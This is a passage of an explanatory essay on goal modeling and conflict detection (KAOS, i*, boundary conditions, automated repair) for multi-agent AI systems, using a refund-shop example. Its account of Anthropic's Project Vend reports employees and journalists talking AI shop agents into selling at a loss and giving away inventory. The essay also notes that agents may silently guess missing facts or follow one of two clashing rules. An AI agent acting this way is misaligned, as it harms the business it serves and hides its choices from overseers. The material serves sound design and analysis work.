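The payments agent can realize the first goal as long as the bank is working and the account has money in it. The second goal combines the Validate subgoal from the original refinement with the words "never if it is not", which come from the shop's other goal, keeping losses low. The refund goal never needed those words, because a claims agent that approved everything would satisfy Validate and get every valid claim paid within 24 hours, though it would also get all the invalid ones paid.

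The owner of the accuracy goal must control the mark and be able to tell whether a claim is valid. This rules out the payments agent. The claims agent controls the mark, but it sees a photo and a description of a broken kettle, not the kettle. The modeler has to apply the tactic again:

- the claim file correctly describes the purchase and the damage
- the claims agent approves a claim exactly when the file satisfies the returns policy, within the time limit

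The claims agent can own the second goal. The first needs two owners, because the shop's order system supplies the date of purchase and the customer supplies the photo. The customer's part is what Matulevičius and Heymans call an expectation, an assumption that software cannot enforce. If an employee inspected returned kettles instead, the employee would own the goal, but posting a kettle back would probably take longer than 24 hours.

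The plane's thrust reversers need a similar chain. The autopilot should reverse thrust when the plane is moving on the runway, but it cannot observe this directly. It receives pulses from a sensor on the wheels. The sensor can be responsible for sending pulses exactly when the wheels turn. No agent can be responsible for the remaining link, which is that the wheels turn exactly when the plane is moving on the runway. This link can fail on a wet runway, where a plane may aquaplane with its wheels still.

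Letier and van Lamsweerde note that writers on formal specification often neglect accuracy goals, although these goals have contributed to many serious accidents. They are even easier to neglect with AI agents. A programmer who has to write "if the claim is valid, pay it" will soon notice that the program has no variable for validity. A language model given the same instruction may well guess validity from whatever text it has, so nobody notices the missing information until somebody examines the payments.

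In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees each chatted with Claude for five minutes about their reading, and an agent then traded used books for them. An agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its person's on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The market fell short mostly because agents lacked information about their people, not because they traded badly. The goal "get me a book I will like" depends on the person's taste, a variable that the agent could barely observe.

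The tactics help a modeler find alternatives but not choose among them. Letier and van Lamsweerde say the tactics let them build fairly large goal graphs significantly faster, but they give no figures. They add that the work still takes a lot of creative thinking and knowledge of the field.

### Delegating through an interface

In i*, an agent takes on work through a dependency, which can be of four types:

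- **Goal dependency.** One actor needs a result and leaves the method to the other. The payments agent depends on the claims agent for a decision on each claim.
- **Task dependency.** The first actor also prescribes the method. The owner depends on the support agent to ask for an order number, then a description, then a photo.
- **Resource dependency.** One actor needs a thing or a piece of information, as the claims agent needs the customer's photo.
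- **Softgoal dependency.** The result has no sharp test, so the actor who depends on it judges whether it is good enough. The owner depends on the support agent for customers who feel fairly treated.

Each dependency lets an actor achieve something it could not achieve alone, but makes it vulnerable if the actor it depends on fails. Whether an AI agent is given a goal or a task also determines how freely it may choose its own method.

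A group around York University in Toronto has extended i* into i+, a language that separates human agents, symbolic agents (programs that follow explicit rules) and neural agents (language models). *Toward a Requirements-Driven Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Developing Trustworthy AI Agent Systems* (Banihashemi, Lespérance and Liaskos, 2026) uses i+ to design a meeting scheduler. The simplest design would give a language model the whole job. The model might then ignore an important participant, and nobody could be sure why it chose its strategy.

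In this design, a person delegates the goal of scheduling a meeting to a symbolic organizer, which follows the goal model step by step. The organizer collects everyone's constraints by email or through an online poll. It delegates the emails to a language model, which writes to a participant, reads the reply and returns three lists: times when the participant is available, times they prefer, and times they could manage if necessary. A constraint solver, also a symbolic agent, then finds the meeting time. Because the organizer's behavior is written in a formal language, an interpreter can search for a run in which the organizer looks for a meeting time before hearing from every important participant.

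The interface limits the errors the language model can make, but some can still pass through. The published program treats a time as available as soon as it appears in the model's list. Suppose a participant writes "Tuesday works unless my flight is late" and the model lists Tuesday. The program accepts the list because it has the right form and Tuesday is among the possible days. Making the list match the email is again an accuracy goal, and the language model is the only agent in the design that has read the email.

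The shop could still gain from this division. A language model would read the customer's message and photo and return an order number, an item and a type of damage. An ordinary program would look up the date of purchase, apply the 30-day limit and compare the amount with the price paid. The model's judgment would then matter mainly for the type of damage, and an employee could check that judgment on a sample of claims.

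### Whether an agent pursues its goal

A realizable goal is one that an agent could meet, but the agent may still not meet it. Yu and Zhao (2026) object to goal-oriented requirements engineering on this basis in *4D-ARE*, a method for specifying AI agents that came out of work at Tencent. They call it the "right idea, wrong era". They argue that goal methods assume agents behave consistently, while agents built on language models are probabilistic. These agents also need prohibitions as primary constraints, where goal methods treat obstacles as exceptions, and they need prompts rather than specifications for code.

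The last two points are easy to answer. KAOS has always had Avoid goals, and its goals have both a formal definition and a plain-language one that can go into a prompt. The point about consistency is more serious.

The usual reply is that the agents have always included fallible people. An ambulance crew may go to the wrong street, and a nurse may miss an alarm. Van Lamsweerde and Letier developed a method for analyzing obstacles because, as they wrote in 2000, requirements and assumptions about agents are often too ideal and some will probably fail from time to time. Realizability excludes goals that even a perfectly reliable agent could not meet, so it doesn't assume that agents are reliable either.

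Yu and Zhao's own opening example also supports goal models more than it counts against them. A manager at a bank asked an agent why a region had reached only 80% of its target. The agent had access to all the relevant data, but it listed figures without explaining the cause. Yu and Zhao blame themselves, since they had never specified what the agent should reason about. A better statement of the goal would have helped even a perfectly consistent agent.

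But AI agents fail differently from people. If a shop gives ten employees an ambiguous rule, they will probably read it differently and a few will ask what it means. Ten agents running on the same model are more likely to make the same mistake, so having one check another gives less protection. Organizations also have long experience of how people fail and ways of holding them to account. *Opportunities and Challenges for GORE in the era of Learning-based AI* (Breaux, Guizzardi and colleagues, 2024) reports a panel discussion that included Eric Yu of i*. The panel saw an advantage in using one concept of an actor for both people and machines, because a modeler can then put off deciding which should do a job. But it warned that people readily attribute to AI systems intentions and reasoning they don't have, and thought it might be better to regard such systems as tools.

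KAOS can accommodate this caution if the modeler records an AI agent's goals as expectations and plans for their failure. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) gives a procedure for this planning. For each goal and the agent responsible for it, the modeler lists the conditions that may prevent the agent from achieving the goal, then derives requirements for human oversight. The oversight must also be assigned to an agent that can carry it out. In the shop, an employee already reviews suspicious claims, but no one can do so on a Saturday.

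### Responsibility at a measured rate

Another answer is to measure how often an agent meets a goal before making the agent responsible for it. Alrajeh, Nowack and colleagues (2026) did this in *Data-Dependent Goal Modeling for ML-Enabled Law Enforcement Systems*, where they used KAOS to design a system that helps British investigators prioritize suspects in online child sexual abuse. They interviewed eleven investigators about their goals. They also had 339 cases of chat logs, forum posts and messages, in which psychologists and linguists had marked nearly 200,000 examples of behavior and language.

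A modeler usually refines the goals and then assigns them. Here the team turned selected goals into machine-learning tasks, trained models and measured their performance before deciding which goals a model could be responsible for. If the performance was too low, they changed the goal, the agent or the data. The goals an agent could be responsible for therefore depended on which data the agency had and how well people had labeled them. KAOS has no explicit support for finding data or managing their quality.

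*Regret Dominates Surprise* (Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) highlights two further gaps that Alrajeh and colleagues identified in KAOS: conditional monitorability and probabilistic responsibility assignment. In the shop, the claims agent may recognize damage in a sharp photo but miss it in a dark one, so whether it can observe the damage depends on the photo. If the agent approves 97% of valid claims on time, the model should record that figure instead of a plain yes.

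Suppose the support agent logs 99% of valid claims on time, the claims agent approves 97% of those on time, and the payments agent pays 99% of the approved claims on time. All three steps succeed for 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.99, or about 95%, of valid claims. At least one step fails for the other 5%, although a quick payment may still make up for late logging. The owner can now decide whether 95% is good enough, a question that would never come up with the yes-or-no version of the model.

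Almohammadi and colleagues say their method fills both gaps. It computes a risk score from logs of how users respond to an agent (how slowly they answer, how often they refuse or give up) and uses the score to decide whether the agent acts, reconsiders or hands over to a person. The score is useful for an agent that looks after an elderly patient, but it doesn't measure how often the agent meets a goal, and it can't be computed for a payments agent, which has no conversations with users. When Almohammadi and colleagues applied the score afterwards to records of seven language models on 208 harmful tasks, it noticeably improved refusals for only two models, both of which already refused more than 80% of the tasks.

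### An AI manager for an AI shopkeeper

A measured rate also holds only while conditions stay similar, and customers can change them on purpose. This happened in a small shop that an AI agent called Claudius ran in Anthropic's offices. In phase one, Claudius lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling at a loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes phase two, for which the company and its partner Andon Labs gave Claudius newer models, better tools and a second agent called Seymour Cash as its manager.

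Cash could set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back. One of Cash's rules was that every financial decision needed its approval. The goal of refusing unwise favors was thus realizable: Cash saw the requests and controlled the answers. The results were mixed:

| After the manager arrived | Change |
|---|---|
| Discounts | down by about 80% |
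| Items given away | down by half |
| Refunds | tripled |
| Store credits | doubled |
| Requests for lenient treatment | more than 100 denied, about eight times as many approved |

Cash, the agent managing the shop, approved nearly nine in ten of the requests it decided. Some nights it chatted with Claudius until morning about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money in spite of Cash, and points out that Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

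This case combines two problems. First, Cash failed to pursue a goal it could have met, which is the problem Yu and Zhao describe. Second, fewer discounts would not have guaranteed a better margin, because refunds and credits also give away revenue. A refinement check could have revealed this second problem before the shop opened.

The more successful changes fit the realizability test well. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, and the goal "never sell at a loss" is not realizable without that information. It could also create payment links and collect the money before ordering, so it no longer had to trust customers to pay later. Anthropic made it check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request, and counted this among the most effective changes. A separate agent for printed merchandise also did well, which Anthropic attributes partly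 to the clear division of roles. These changes were made over the same months that new models were introduced and employees were getting tired of haggling, so it is not possible to tell from the report how much each change contributed.

Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, which are now old models. On Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model runs a simulated vending business for a year, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average balance of about $15,500, about 40% more than Claude Opus 4.7. Newer models are clearly better at running a shop, and might make better managers. *Project Swap* found that the model behind an agent affected its negotiating results more than the instructions did, so a weak manager may improve more from a better model than from a better-written goal. But a bank balance does not measure whether an agent keeps to a rule when someone argues with it at length. When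 Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the shop, the reporters talked the agent into giving away all of its inventory, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

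## Goals that cannot all be met

An agent that can meet each of its goals separately may still face situations where it cannot meet them all. The shop's payments agent controls every transfer, so every rule about when money may go out applies to it. One rule may require it to pay valid claims, while another forbids it to pay customers whom the fraud agent suspects. Both rules are sensible, and the agent can usually follow both, but they clash when a suspected customer has a valid claim. An agent built on a language model will then probably follow one rule without telling anyone, so the owner needs to find the clash before it happens.

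*Managing Conflicts in Goal-Driven Requirements Engineering* (van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier, 1998) defines this kind of clash. Goals are in conflict if, given the domain properties, no course of events satisfies them all. Goals are divergent if no course of events satisfies them all once a certain condition, called the boundary condition, holds, and that condition could arise. A conflict is a special case of divergence in which the boundary condition is always true. Van Lamsweerde later wrote that goals that clash only under some condition are far more common than cases where one person wants P and another wants the opposite.

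### Three conditions

The exact definition uses a few more symbols from temporal logic. ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or", □ means "always from now on", and ○ means "at the next moment". ◊ still means "at some point from now on". → means "if … then" at a single moment, and P ⇒ Q from the refund refinement is short for □(P → Q).

Goals G1 to Gn are divergent, given the domain properties Dom, if there is a boundary condition B for which three things hold:

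1. {Dom, B, G1, …, Gn} ⊨ false
2. For each goal Gi, {Dom, B, all the goals except Gi} ⊭ false
3. B is not simply ¬(G1 ∧ … ∧ Gn)

The first condition means that once B holds, nothing the agents do can satisfy all the goals. The second means that if the modeler drops any one goal, the others become compatible with B again, so every goal contributes to the conflict. It also excludes a B that could never happen, because an impossible condition would contradict the remaining goals whichever one was dropped. The third excludes a B that only states that at least one of the goals is not met.

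*Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking*, by Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues, uses this third condition, as does later work on automatic detection. Van Lamsweerde's third condition is instead feasibility, which means that the environment of the agents responsible for the goals must be able to bring about B. A modeler can easily check both.

### The mine pump

The standard example is the mine pump again. This time the controller receives signals for high water (h) and for methane (m), and it switches the pump (p) on and off. Running the pump in methane could cause an explosion. Carvalho, Degiovanni and colleagues (2023), in *ACoRe*, a method that proposes repairs for such clashes, write the two goals and one domain property like this:

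- G1: □(m → ○¬p), so when there is methane, the pump is off at the next moment
- G2: □(h → ○p), so when the water is high, the pump is on at the next moment
- Dom: □((p ∧ ○p) → ○○¬h), so after the pump has run for two moments in a row, the water is no longer high

The boundary condition B is ◊(h ∧ m), which means that high water and methane occur together at some point. G1 then requires the pump to be off at the next moment and G2 requires it to be on, so the goals cannot both be met. Without G1, the controller can run the pump in the methane until the water falls. Without G2, it can leave the pump off and let the mine flood. Both outcomes are bad, but the second condition requires only that they be consistent. B is not the negation of the goals, because the controller could also break G1 by running the pump in methane when the water is not high. B is feasible, since water and gas can rise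 together whatever the controller does.

A plain consistency check misses this problem because the goals and the domain property can all hold in a mine where the water never gets high.

The same weakness affects nearly every rule of the form "whenever X happens, do Y", since all such rules hold if X never happens. Suppose the shop's owner writes "pay valid claims within 24 hours" and the accountant writes "pay no claim in the first 48 hours". These rules would pass a consistency check, even though most people would call them contradictory, because both hold in a shop where nobody submits a claim. Formally, this is a divergence whose boundary condition is that somebody submits a valid claim. It becomes an outright conflict only if the modeler records, as a domain property, that customers submit valid claims.

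Boundary conditions are also not unique, and some are much less informative than others. *Identifying Boundary Conditions with the Syntax and Semantic Information of Goals* (2022) gives another one for the pump:

(h ∧ ○¬p) ∨ ◊(m ∧ ○p)

In words, either the water is high at the start and the pump is then off, or at some point there is methane and the pump is then on. This formula meets all three conditions. Each half breaks one of the goals, and dropping either goal makes one half possible. The formula differs from the full negation only because its first half is limited to the start. But an engineer learns little more from it than that the goals fail when the controller breaks one of them. "High water and methane together" is more useful because it includes only things the controller cannot choose, so it describes the situation before either goal is broken.

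### A valid claim on a flagged account

Suppose each customer has an account with the shop, and refunds go out through it. After a bad month the owner adds a rule that once the fraud agent flags an account, no money leaves it. The rule is stricter than the old hold on single claims, and the owner has not said how an account gets unflagged. The modeler needs four statements:

- P: the customer submits a valid claim
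- Q: the shop pays the claim
- R: the account is flagged for fraud
- S: money leaves the account

The goals and the domain property are then:

- Refund: □(P → ◊Q), so valid claims are eventually paid
- Freeze: □(R → □¬S), so once an account is flagged, no money ever leaves it
- Dom: □(Q → S), because paying a refund is money leaving the account

These two goals fit the Achieve-Avoid pattern from the 1998 paper. One goal is to achieve something, the other is to avoid something under certain circumstances, and achieving the first thing involves the thing to be avoided. The pattern supplies a boundary condition, ◊(P ∧ R), which here means that at some point a customer submits a valid claim on a flagged account.

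To check the first condition, suppose this happens on Tuesday at noon. The Refund goal requires the shop to pay the claim at noon or later. Under the domain property, money leaves the account when the shop pays. The Freeze goal forbids any money from leaving the account at noon or later. These requirements cannot all be met. The shop's actual Refund goal has a 24-hour limit, but the conflict remains because a shop that can never pay the claim cannot pay it within 24 hours.

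The second condition holds because either goal alone is compatible with the boundary condition. Without the Refund goal, the claim can stay unpaid forever while the account stays frozen. Without the Freeze goal, the shop can pay despite the flag.

The boundary condition meets the third requirement because it is narrower than the negation of the goals. The goals fail if a valid claim is never paid or money leaves a flagged account, and a claim could go unpaid with no account flagged, for example because the shop went bankrupt. The boundary condition is also feasible. The customer controls the claim and the fraud agent controls the flag, so they can produce it without the payments agent doing anything, and fraud detectors do flag honest customers.

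The divergence depends on the domain property. Suppose the freeze applied only to store credit, and refunds went straight from the shop's bank account to the customer's card. Paying a claim would then not take money out of the customer's account, and the two goals would never clash. An owner who hears about this divergence should therefore first check that the property is true.

An owner could also remove this boundary condition by declaring claims on flagged accounts invalid, since P and R could then not hold together. The conflict would remain, though, because the shop's terms judge a claim as of the moment the customer submits it. If a flag arrived an hour later, the claim would still be valid and the money would be frozen.

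A real freeze would presumably end when an employee cleared the account. It would then no longer conflict with "valid claims are eventually paid", provided that somebody eventually clears every honest customer, but it would still conflict with "valid claims are paid within 24 hours". The boundary condition becomes a valid claim on an account that stays flagged for the following 24 hours. With no reviewer at work from Friday evening to Monday morning, that could happen every weekend.

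### Finding divergences

Matching goals to patterns takes the least work. The 1998 paper has three patterns, and a second one also fits the shop. It covers pairs of goals of the form □(P → ◊Q) and □(Q → P), meaning that Q must eventually follow whenever P holds, but may happen only while P holds. In the shop, the payments agent should pay every approved claim, and should pay a claim only while the claim is approved. These goals conflict if the approval is permanently withdrawn before the payment goes out, which is the pattern's boundary condition. Few people would notice the conflict, because the two goals look like halves of the same rule. But if the claims agent approves a claim at noon and withdraws its approval at one, before the claim is paid, the payments agent still has a duty to pay and no longer has permission. The shop has to decide whether withdrawing an approval also cancels the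 duty.

A modeler whose goals do not match a pattern can work backwards from the failure of one goal. If the goals cannot all be met when a condition B holds, then B and all the goals but one imply that the remaining goal fails. So the modeler picks one goal and looks for a condition that, together with the other goals and the domain properties, would be enough to make it fail.

Van Lamsweerde shows this with a scientific journal example based on a real situation. Authors should never learn who reviewed their paper, and they should receive each report exactly as the reviewer wrote it. The derivation starts from the failure of the first goal, when an author finds out who the reviewer is. One domain property is that this happens when the author receives a report whose writer can be identified from the text. Another is that a reviewer is identifiable if they are the only well-known French expert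 on the subject, because the report will contain typically French mistakes in English. Meeting the second goal means that nobody corrects these mistakes before the author sees them.

The boundary condition is therefore that the only French expert in the field reviews the paper and the journal passes on the report unchanged. If the modeler goes back one step and instead uses the domain property that a signature also identifies the reviewer, they get a second boundary condition, which is that the report is signed.

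Working backwards takes some skill, since someone has to choose a goal to negate and a property to apply at each step. In 2016 Degiovanni and colleagues automated the search with a tableau, a graph of all the ways in which a formula can be true. In outline, the software does the following:

1. It combines the goals and the domain properties into one formula and splits this into what must hold now and what must hold from the next moment on. "Always f" becomes "f now, and always f from the next moment". "Eventually f" creates two branches: either f holds now, or "eventually f" still has to come true from the next moment on.
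2. It does the same for each following moment. When it reaches a combination of demands that it has already handled, it links back to that combination, so the graph remains finite although time goes on forever.
3. It deletes states that require something to be both true and false, states whose successors are all gone, and states with an "eventually" that no path can fulfill. If the starting point goes too, the goals contradict one another outright and the search ends.
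4. Otherwise it looks for ways to violate what the remaining graph requires. For "always" goals, these are steps that lead out of the graph. For "eventually" goals, they are paths that go round forever without the promised event. It turns each into a formula, which is a candidate boundary condition.
5. It tests every candidate against the three conditions and discards those that fail.

The last step removes a lot. For a railway crossing, the software produced five candidates and only one was a real boundary condition.

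Degiovanni and colleagues also ran the method on the Achieve-Avoid pattern and found boundary conditions that the pattern does not supply. The pattern's formula, ◊(P ∧ R), covers a customer who submits a claim on an account that is already flagged. One of the computed formulas covers a customer who submits a claim on a clean account that is flagged at the next moment, while the claim is still unpaid. This happened to the customer who submitted a claim on Friday evening. Someone who relied on the pattern alone might have told the support agent to warn customers with flagged accounts before they submit a claim, which would not have helped that customer.

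The method also handles goals outside the patterns. In a simplified network protocol, a sender must wait for an acknowledgement of each packet before sending the next. In one of the boundary conditions the method computes, a packet arrives but its acknowledgement never does. AI agents that wait for one another's replies could get stuck in the same way.

The results for the mine pump are less convincing. In the worked example, which ignores the one-moment delay before the pump reacts, three kinds of state survive the deletions:

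- no methane and no high water
- no methane and the pump on
- the pump off and no high water

The candidate is that at some moment none of these is the case. This is more general than "high water and methane together", as Degiovanni and colleagues point out. But Boolean algebra shows that none of the three is the case exactly when the pump is running in methane or standing still in high water, so the candidate is the negation of the two goals, written differently. The third condition should exclude it, but the software checks that condition only by comparing how the formulas are written.

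*How to Identify Boundary Conditions with Contrasty Metric?* (2021) describes generality as a measure that researchers proposed for reducing redundant boundary conditions. By the first condition, however, every boundary condition implies that the goals are not all met, so the most general candidate is always that plain negation. Someone who keeps only the most general formulas therefore tends to keep the least informative ones. For an owner who has to act on the result, a narrow condition that describes a recognizable situation is usually better.

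The method can also miss divergences, so goals may conflict even when the software reports no conflict. Suppose one goal requires the payments agent to run at every moment from tomorrow on, and another requires it to stop at some point for maintenance. Both can be met only if it stops today, so "the agent runs all day today" is a boundary condition. The software cannot find this condition because every formula it generates contains "always", "eventually" or "next", and this one needs none of them.

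### Clashes over money, words and degree

Competition for a shared budget can also be a divergence, if somebody writes down the costs. Suppose the shop spends 5 cents on language models to answer a customer about a claim and 20 cents to check the claim for fraud. The support agent should answer every customer the same day, the fraud agent should check every claim the same day, and the shop should spend no more than $40 a day on models. Each claim costs 25 cents, so $40 covers 160 claims, and the boundary condition is a day with more than 160 claims.

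These goals clash only when all three apply. On a day with 200 claims, the shop can answer and check every claim for $50 if there is no limit. It can stay within the limit if it only answers claims, for $10, or only checks them, for exactly $40. A reviewer who compared the goals two at a time would find no conflict. The formal definition covers this case because it applies to any number of goals. The 2016 software works with statements that are either true or false and cannot do the arithmetic, so the modeler would have to calculate the figure of 160 and enter it as a fact.

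Conflicts are harder to detect when two agents use the same word differently. Robinson, Pawlowski and Volkov's 2003 survey, *Requirements Interaction Management*, names varied terminology as a source of conflict in large requirements documents, especially when several analysts write them. In the shop, the support agent may use "closed" for a conversation that has ended, and the claims agent may use it for a claim that has been decided. "Remove closed claims from the list" is harmless if "closed" means decided, but it loses undecided claims if "closed" means that the conversation has ended. If the modeler uses one symbol for both senses, the software treats them as the same fact. It may report a conflict that does not exist or miss one that does, and the formulas do not show which has happened.

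Agents' methods can also conflict when their goals are compatible. Robinson and colleagues define this as a conflict between implementations, in which each component meets its own requirement but the two don't work together. For instance, the support agent might lock a customer's record during a chat so that nobody changes it. The claims agent then cannot record its decision. The test for divergence doesn't detect this conflict unless somebody adds the lock to the model, because neither goal includes one. Such conflicts could be common among AI agents, which often choose their own methods.

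The test does not apply to softgoals that conflict. The shop wants customers to feel fairly treated and wants low losses from fraud, and stricter checks help the second goal but hurt the first. Neither goal has a precise criterion for being met, so there is no formula to contradict and no specific condition under which the conflict begins. Van Lamsweerde's *Requirements Engineering in the Year 00* describes an alternative in which the modeler marks whether each goal contributes positively or negatively to another and traces these marks through the graph. This shows where there is a trade-off, but not when it becomes a problem.

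The test can work on a softgoal if somebody gives the softgoal a threshold. In San Francisco's BART system, the safety goal requires that the speed commanded to an accelerating train not exceed its actual speed by too much, and the permitted excess depends on the distance to the next obstacle. The comfort goal requires that the commanded speed not be too close to the actual speed. If comfort requires a difference of more than 7 miles per hour, the boundary condition is that an accelerating train is close enough to an obstacle for the permitted excess to be 7 miles per hour or less.

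The same step would make the dispute between the sales agent and the finance agent precise. "Close deals quickly" and "protect the margin" are in tension but don't strictly contradict each other. Suppose instead that the sales agent must offer 10% off to any customer ready to sign this week and must close the deal, while the finance agent must refuse any deal with a margin under 20%. A product with a list price of $100 then sells for $90, and a 20% margin on that is $18, so the two rules conflict if the product costs the company more than $72. The company can look up the affected products and decide in advance which agent should give way.

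### Facts that nobody recorded

All these methods find only clashes that follow from what is in the model. If the statement "paying a refund is money leaving the account" is missing from the shop's model, they can no longer find the divergence between refunds and the freeze. The software treats "the shop pays the claim" and "money leaves the account" as unrelated symbols, so one can be true while the other is false. A person would hardly think to write the connection down, because it is too obvious.

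In other cases, nobody thought of the missing fact. Robinson and colleagues describe how a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw. To keep pilots from braking in the air, the software allowed braking only when the wheels registered the plane's full weight. The plane landed on a wet runway in high winds, the wheels did not register the full weight, and for up to nine seconds the crew had no spoilers, brakes or reverse thrust. The plane hit an earth bank, and people died. "No braking until the wheels carry the full weight" and "brake after landing" are divergent goals, and the boundary condition is a plane that has landed without its full weight on the wheels. No check could have derived this condition from a model that assumed every landed plane has its full weight on its wheels.

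Robinson and colleagues accept that time and money limit how much of the surroundings a model can cover. For any two requirements, they suggest asking whether some condition could make them clash, and then how likely that condition is. If it is unlikely, the analysis can wait. But estimating the likelihood requires someone who knows the surroundings, and with many agents that person may not have written any of the goals. In the shop, whoever set up the payment system probably knows best that refunds go out through customers' accounts, but the owner wrote the refund goal, and the freeze was added after a bad month of fraud.

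## Resolving, ranking or tolerating conflicts

Refunds and the freeze clash whenever a customer with a valid claim has a flagged account. The owner can resolve this by changing the goals, when they apply, or who is responsible for them. The 1998 paper that defined divergence also set out tactics for doing this, and Robinson and colleagues list them with examples in their survey.

One tactic is to keep the boundary condition from arising. If a plane's braking rules clash on a wet runway, an airline can send the plane elsewhere when it rains. Similarly, the shop could close its refund form to flagged accounts. The goals would no longer clash on those accounts, but the shop would still owe the customer a refund for the broken kettle. Closing the form also wouldn't prevent a clash when the fraud agent flags an account after the claim comes in.

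Another tactic lets a goal fail temporarily, then requires the agents to restore it. A library reader wants to keep a book for as long as they need it, while the library wants every book back after a set number of days. When a reader needs a book for longer, the library can make them give it up temporarily. In the shop, the payments agent could miss the 24-hour limit during a freeze but would have to pay within 4 hours of the freeze ending.

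Some conflicts develop only if their cause persists, and a new goal can require ending that cause early. For example, a hospital patient may die if a monitor reading stays above its limit for too long, so someone must bring it down before then. Similarly, if a flag on an account lasts an hour, the refund can still be on time, but if it lasts 24 hours, the refund is certain to be late.

When agents compete for a resource, the organization can add a reservation policy. On the day with 200 claims, the shop could reserve $10 of its $40 model budget for answering every customer. The remaining $30 would pay for 150 fraud checks, and the shop would have to choose which 50 claims to leave unchecked.

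Changing who is responsible sometimes removes a conflict with little loss to either side. A meeting's organizer needs to know when the participants are free, but the participants may not want the organizer to know their other commitments. A separate scheduler can collect this information and announce only the date.

Repairing one conflict can cause new ones or remove several at once. Robinson and colleagues describe two opposite ways to work through a long list of conflicts. An analyst can start with the requirements involved in the most conflicts, which shortens the list quickly. Or the analyst can start with the easy cases, as research on negotiation suggests, because early agreements build trust. That trust may matter to the sales and finance managers who set the AI agents' goals, even though the agents themselves don't need it.

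### Weakening one goal

The most common repair in the formal literature is to weaken a goal so that it no longer applies when the boundary condition holds. In the mine, the pump must be off when there is methane (G1) and on when the water is high (G2). Letier and colleagues worked out two repairs by hand:

- Keep G1 and weaken G2 to □((h ∧ ¬m) → ○p), so the pump must go on when the water is high and there is no methane.
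- Keep G2 and weaken G1 to □((m ∧ ¬h) → ○¬p), so the pump must go off when there is methane and the water is not high.

Each repair adds one condition to one goal, and either repair makes the goals compatible when gas and high water occur together. The formulas are symmetric, but in the mine weakening G2 risks a flood, while weakening G1 risks an explosion. Which is worse depends on whether miners are underground and how fast they can get out, and the model has no symbol for miners. An engineer who accepts the risk of a flood would probably also add a goal to get the miners out in time.

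The shop can weaken its refund goal by exempting flagged accounts. The obvious wording is that a valid claim on an account that is not flagged gets paid within 24 hours:

(P ∧ ¬R) ⇒ ◊≤24h Q

This repair is incomplete, because the exemption also has to cover flags that arrive while the claim is waiting:

P ⇒ ◊≤24h (Q ∨ R)

In words, either the shop pays a valid claim within 24 hours or the account is flagged within that time. This removes the clash as long as flags are never removed, which is the owner's current rule. If a flag could be removed while the freeze continued, a later claim on that account would be neither exempt nor payable.

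The exemption needs no extra staff, but an honest customer with a flagged account never gets the refund, and this counts as a success in the model. Although the goals are now consistent, the fraud agent could satisfy the new refund goal by flagging every account within a day, which no sensible owner wants.

The owner can instead weaken the freeze and hold the money only until a reviewer clears the account. With C for "the account is cleared" and W for "unless", the rule becomes:

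□(R → (¬S W C))

The refund goal keeps its 24-hour limit, so the fraud review has to end early enough to leave the claims agent 4 of the 19 hours allowed for validation. A reviewer therefore has to clear the Friday evening customer's account by 10 a.m. on Saturday.

This timed hold depends on the assumption that reviewers clear every valid claim. If a reviewer looks at an honest customer's unusually large claim on Saturday morning and decides that it is fraud, the review goal is met because the review finished on time, but the refund goal fails. No reviewer can guarantee to recognize every honest customer, since fraudsters try to look like them. The modeler should therefore record the assumption, and the shop should check it, for instance by counting how many rejected customers later prove that their claims were valid.

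The fraud agent could also flag the same account again on Saturday at noon, so the model needs another goal that a cleared account stays clear until the claim has been paid. The timed hold is closer to what the owner originally wanted than the exemption is, but the owner has to pay someone to work on Saturday morning.

### Searching for repairs automatically

The ACoRe method of Carvalho and colleagues, from 2023, looks for such repairs by itself. Its input is a set of goals, the domain properties and the boundary conditions that other software has found. It rewrites the goals and leaves the domain properties alone, since those are facts. The new goals count as a resolution if they meet three conditions:

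1. They are consistent with the domain properties.
2. They are consistent with the boundary condition.
3. They are similar enough to the old goals.

The software makes small random changes to the formulas, such as replacing "eventually" with "always" or one symbol with another. Some versions also combine parts of two candidates. The software scores each candidate on four objectives: whether the goals are consistent, what share of the boundary conditions it resolves, how few edits separate its text from the original, and how far it permits the same courses of events as the original. It keeps good candidates, changes them again, and stops after 1,000 candidates.

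Carvalho and colleagues tested ACoRe on 25 specifications from the literature. It found at least one repair for each specification with either of two genetic algorithms, which imitate natural selection. It typically offered one to eight repairs, few enough for an engineer to read. Engineers had repaired eight of the specifications by hand, and ACoRe matched three of these repairs, including the one for the mine pump. Unguided random changes also produced a valid repair for most specifications, so finding some repair seems much easier than finding the one an engineer would choose.

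One reason is that ACoRe measures similarity to the goals as written, on the assumption that engineers wrote nearly what they meant. A tiny change to the text can remove most of a goal's meaning. The freeze is □(R → □¬S). Changing one symbol, the first □, to ◊ gives a rule that holds if the account is unflagged at even one moment. This rule is consistent with paying refunds on flagged accounts, but it would stop hardly any fraud. The other similarity measure should score this candidate poorly, because the candidate permits many courses of events that the freeze forbids. The two pump repairs are harder to separate, because each adds one condition of the same length and the scores don't take explosions into account.

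The published definition also has a gap that matters for the shop, because its second condition leaves out the domain properties. Refunds and the freeze clash only because paying a refund takes money out of the account. Without that fact, the original goals are consistent with a valid claim on a flagged account, so they would count as their own repair. Adding the domain properties to the second condition would close the gap.

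An older tool, DealMaker, leaves more of the choice to a person. Robinson and colleagues report that it produced an average of ten types of resolution per conflict, some of them not obvious beforehand. In a dispute over how long a library should lend books, it charted how well each proposal suited the librarian and the reader on renewal cost, use and length of loan. The analyst looked at the charts and asked for more proposals until one was acceptable. This seems a better use of automation for an organization, because the managers see what each of them would give up.

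### Ranking instructions instead

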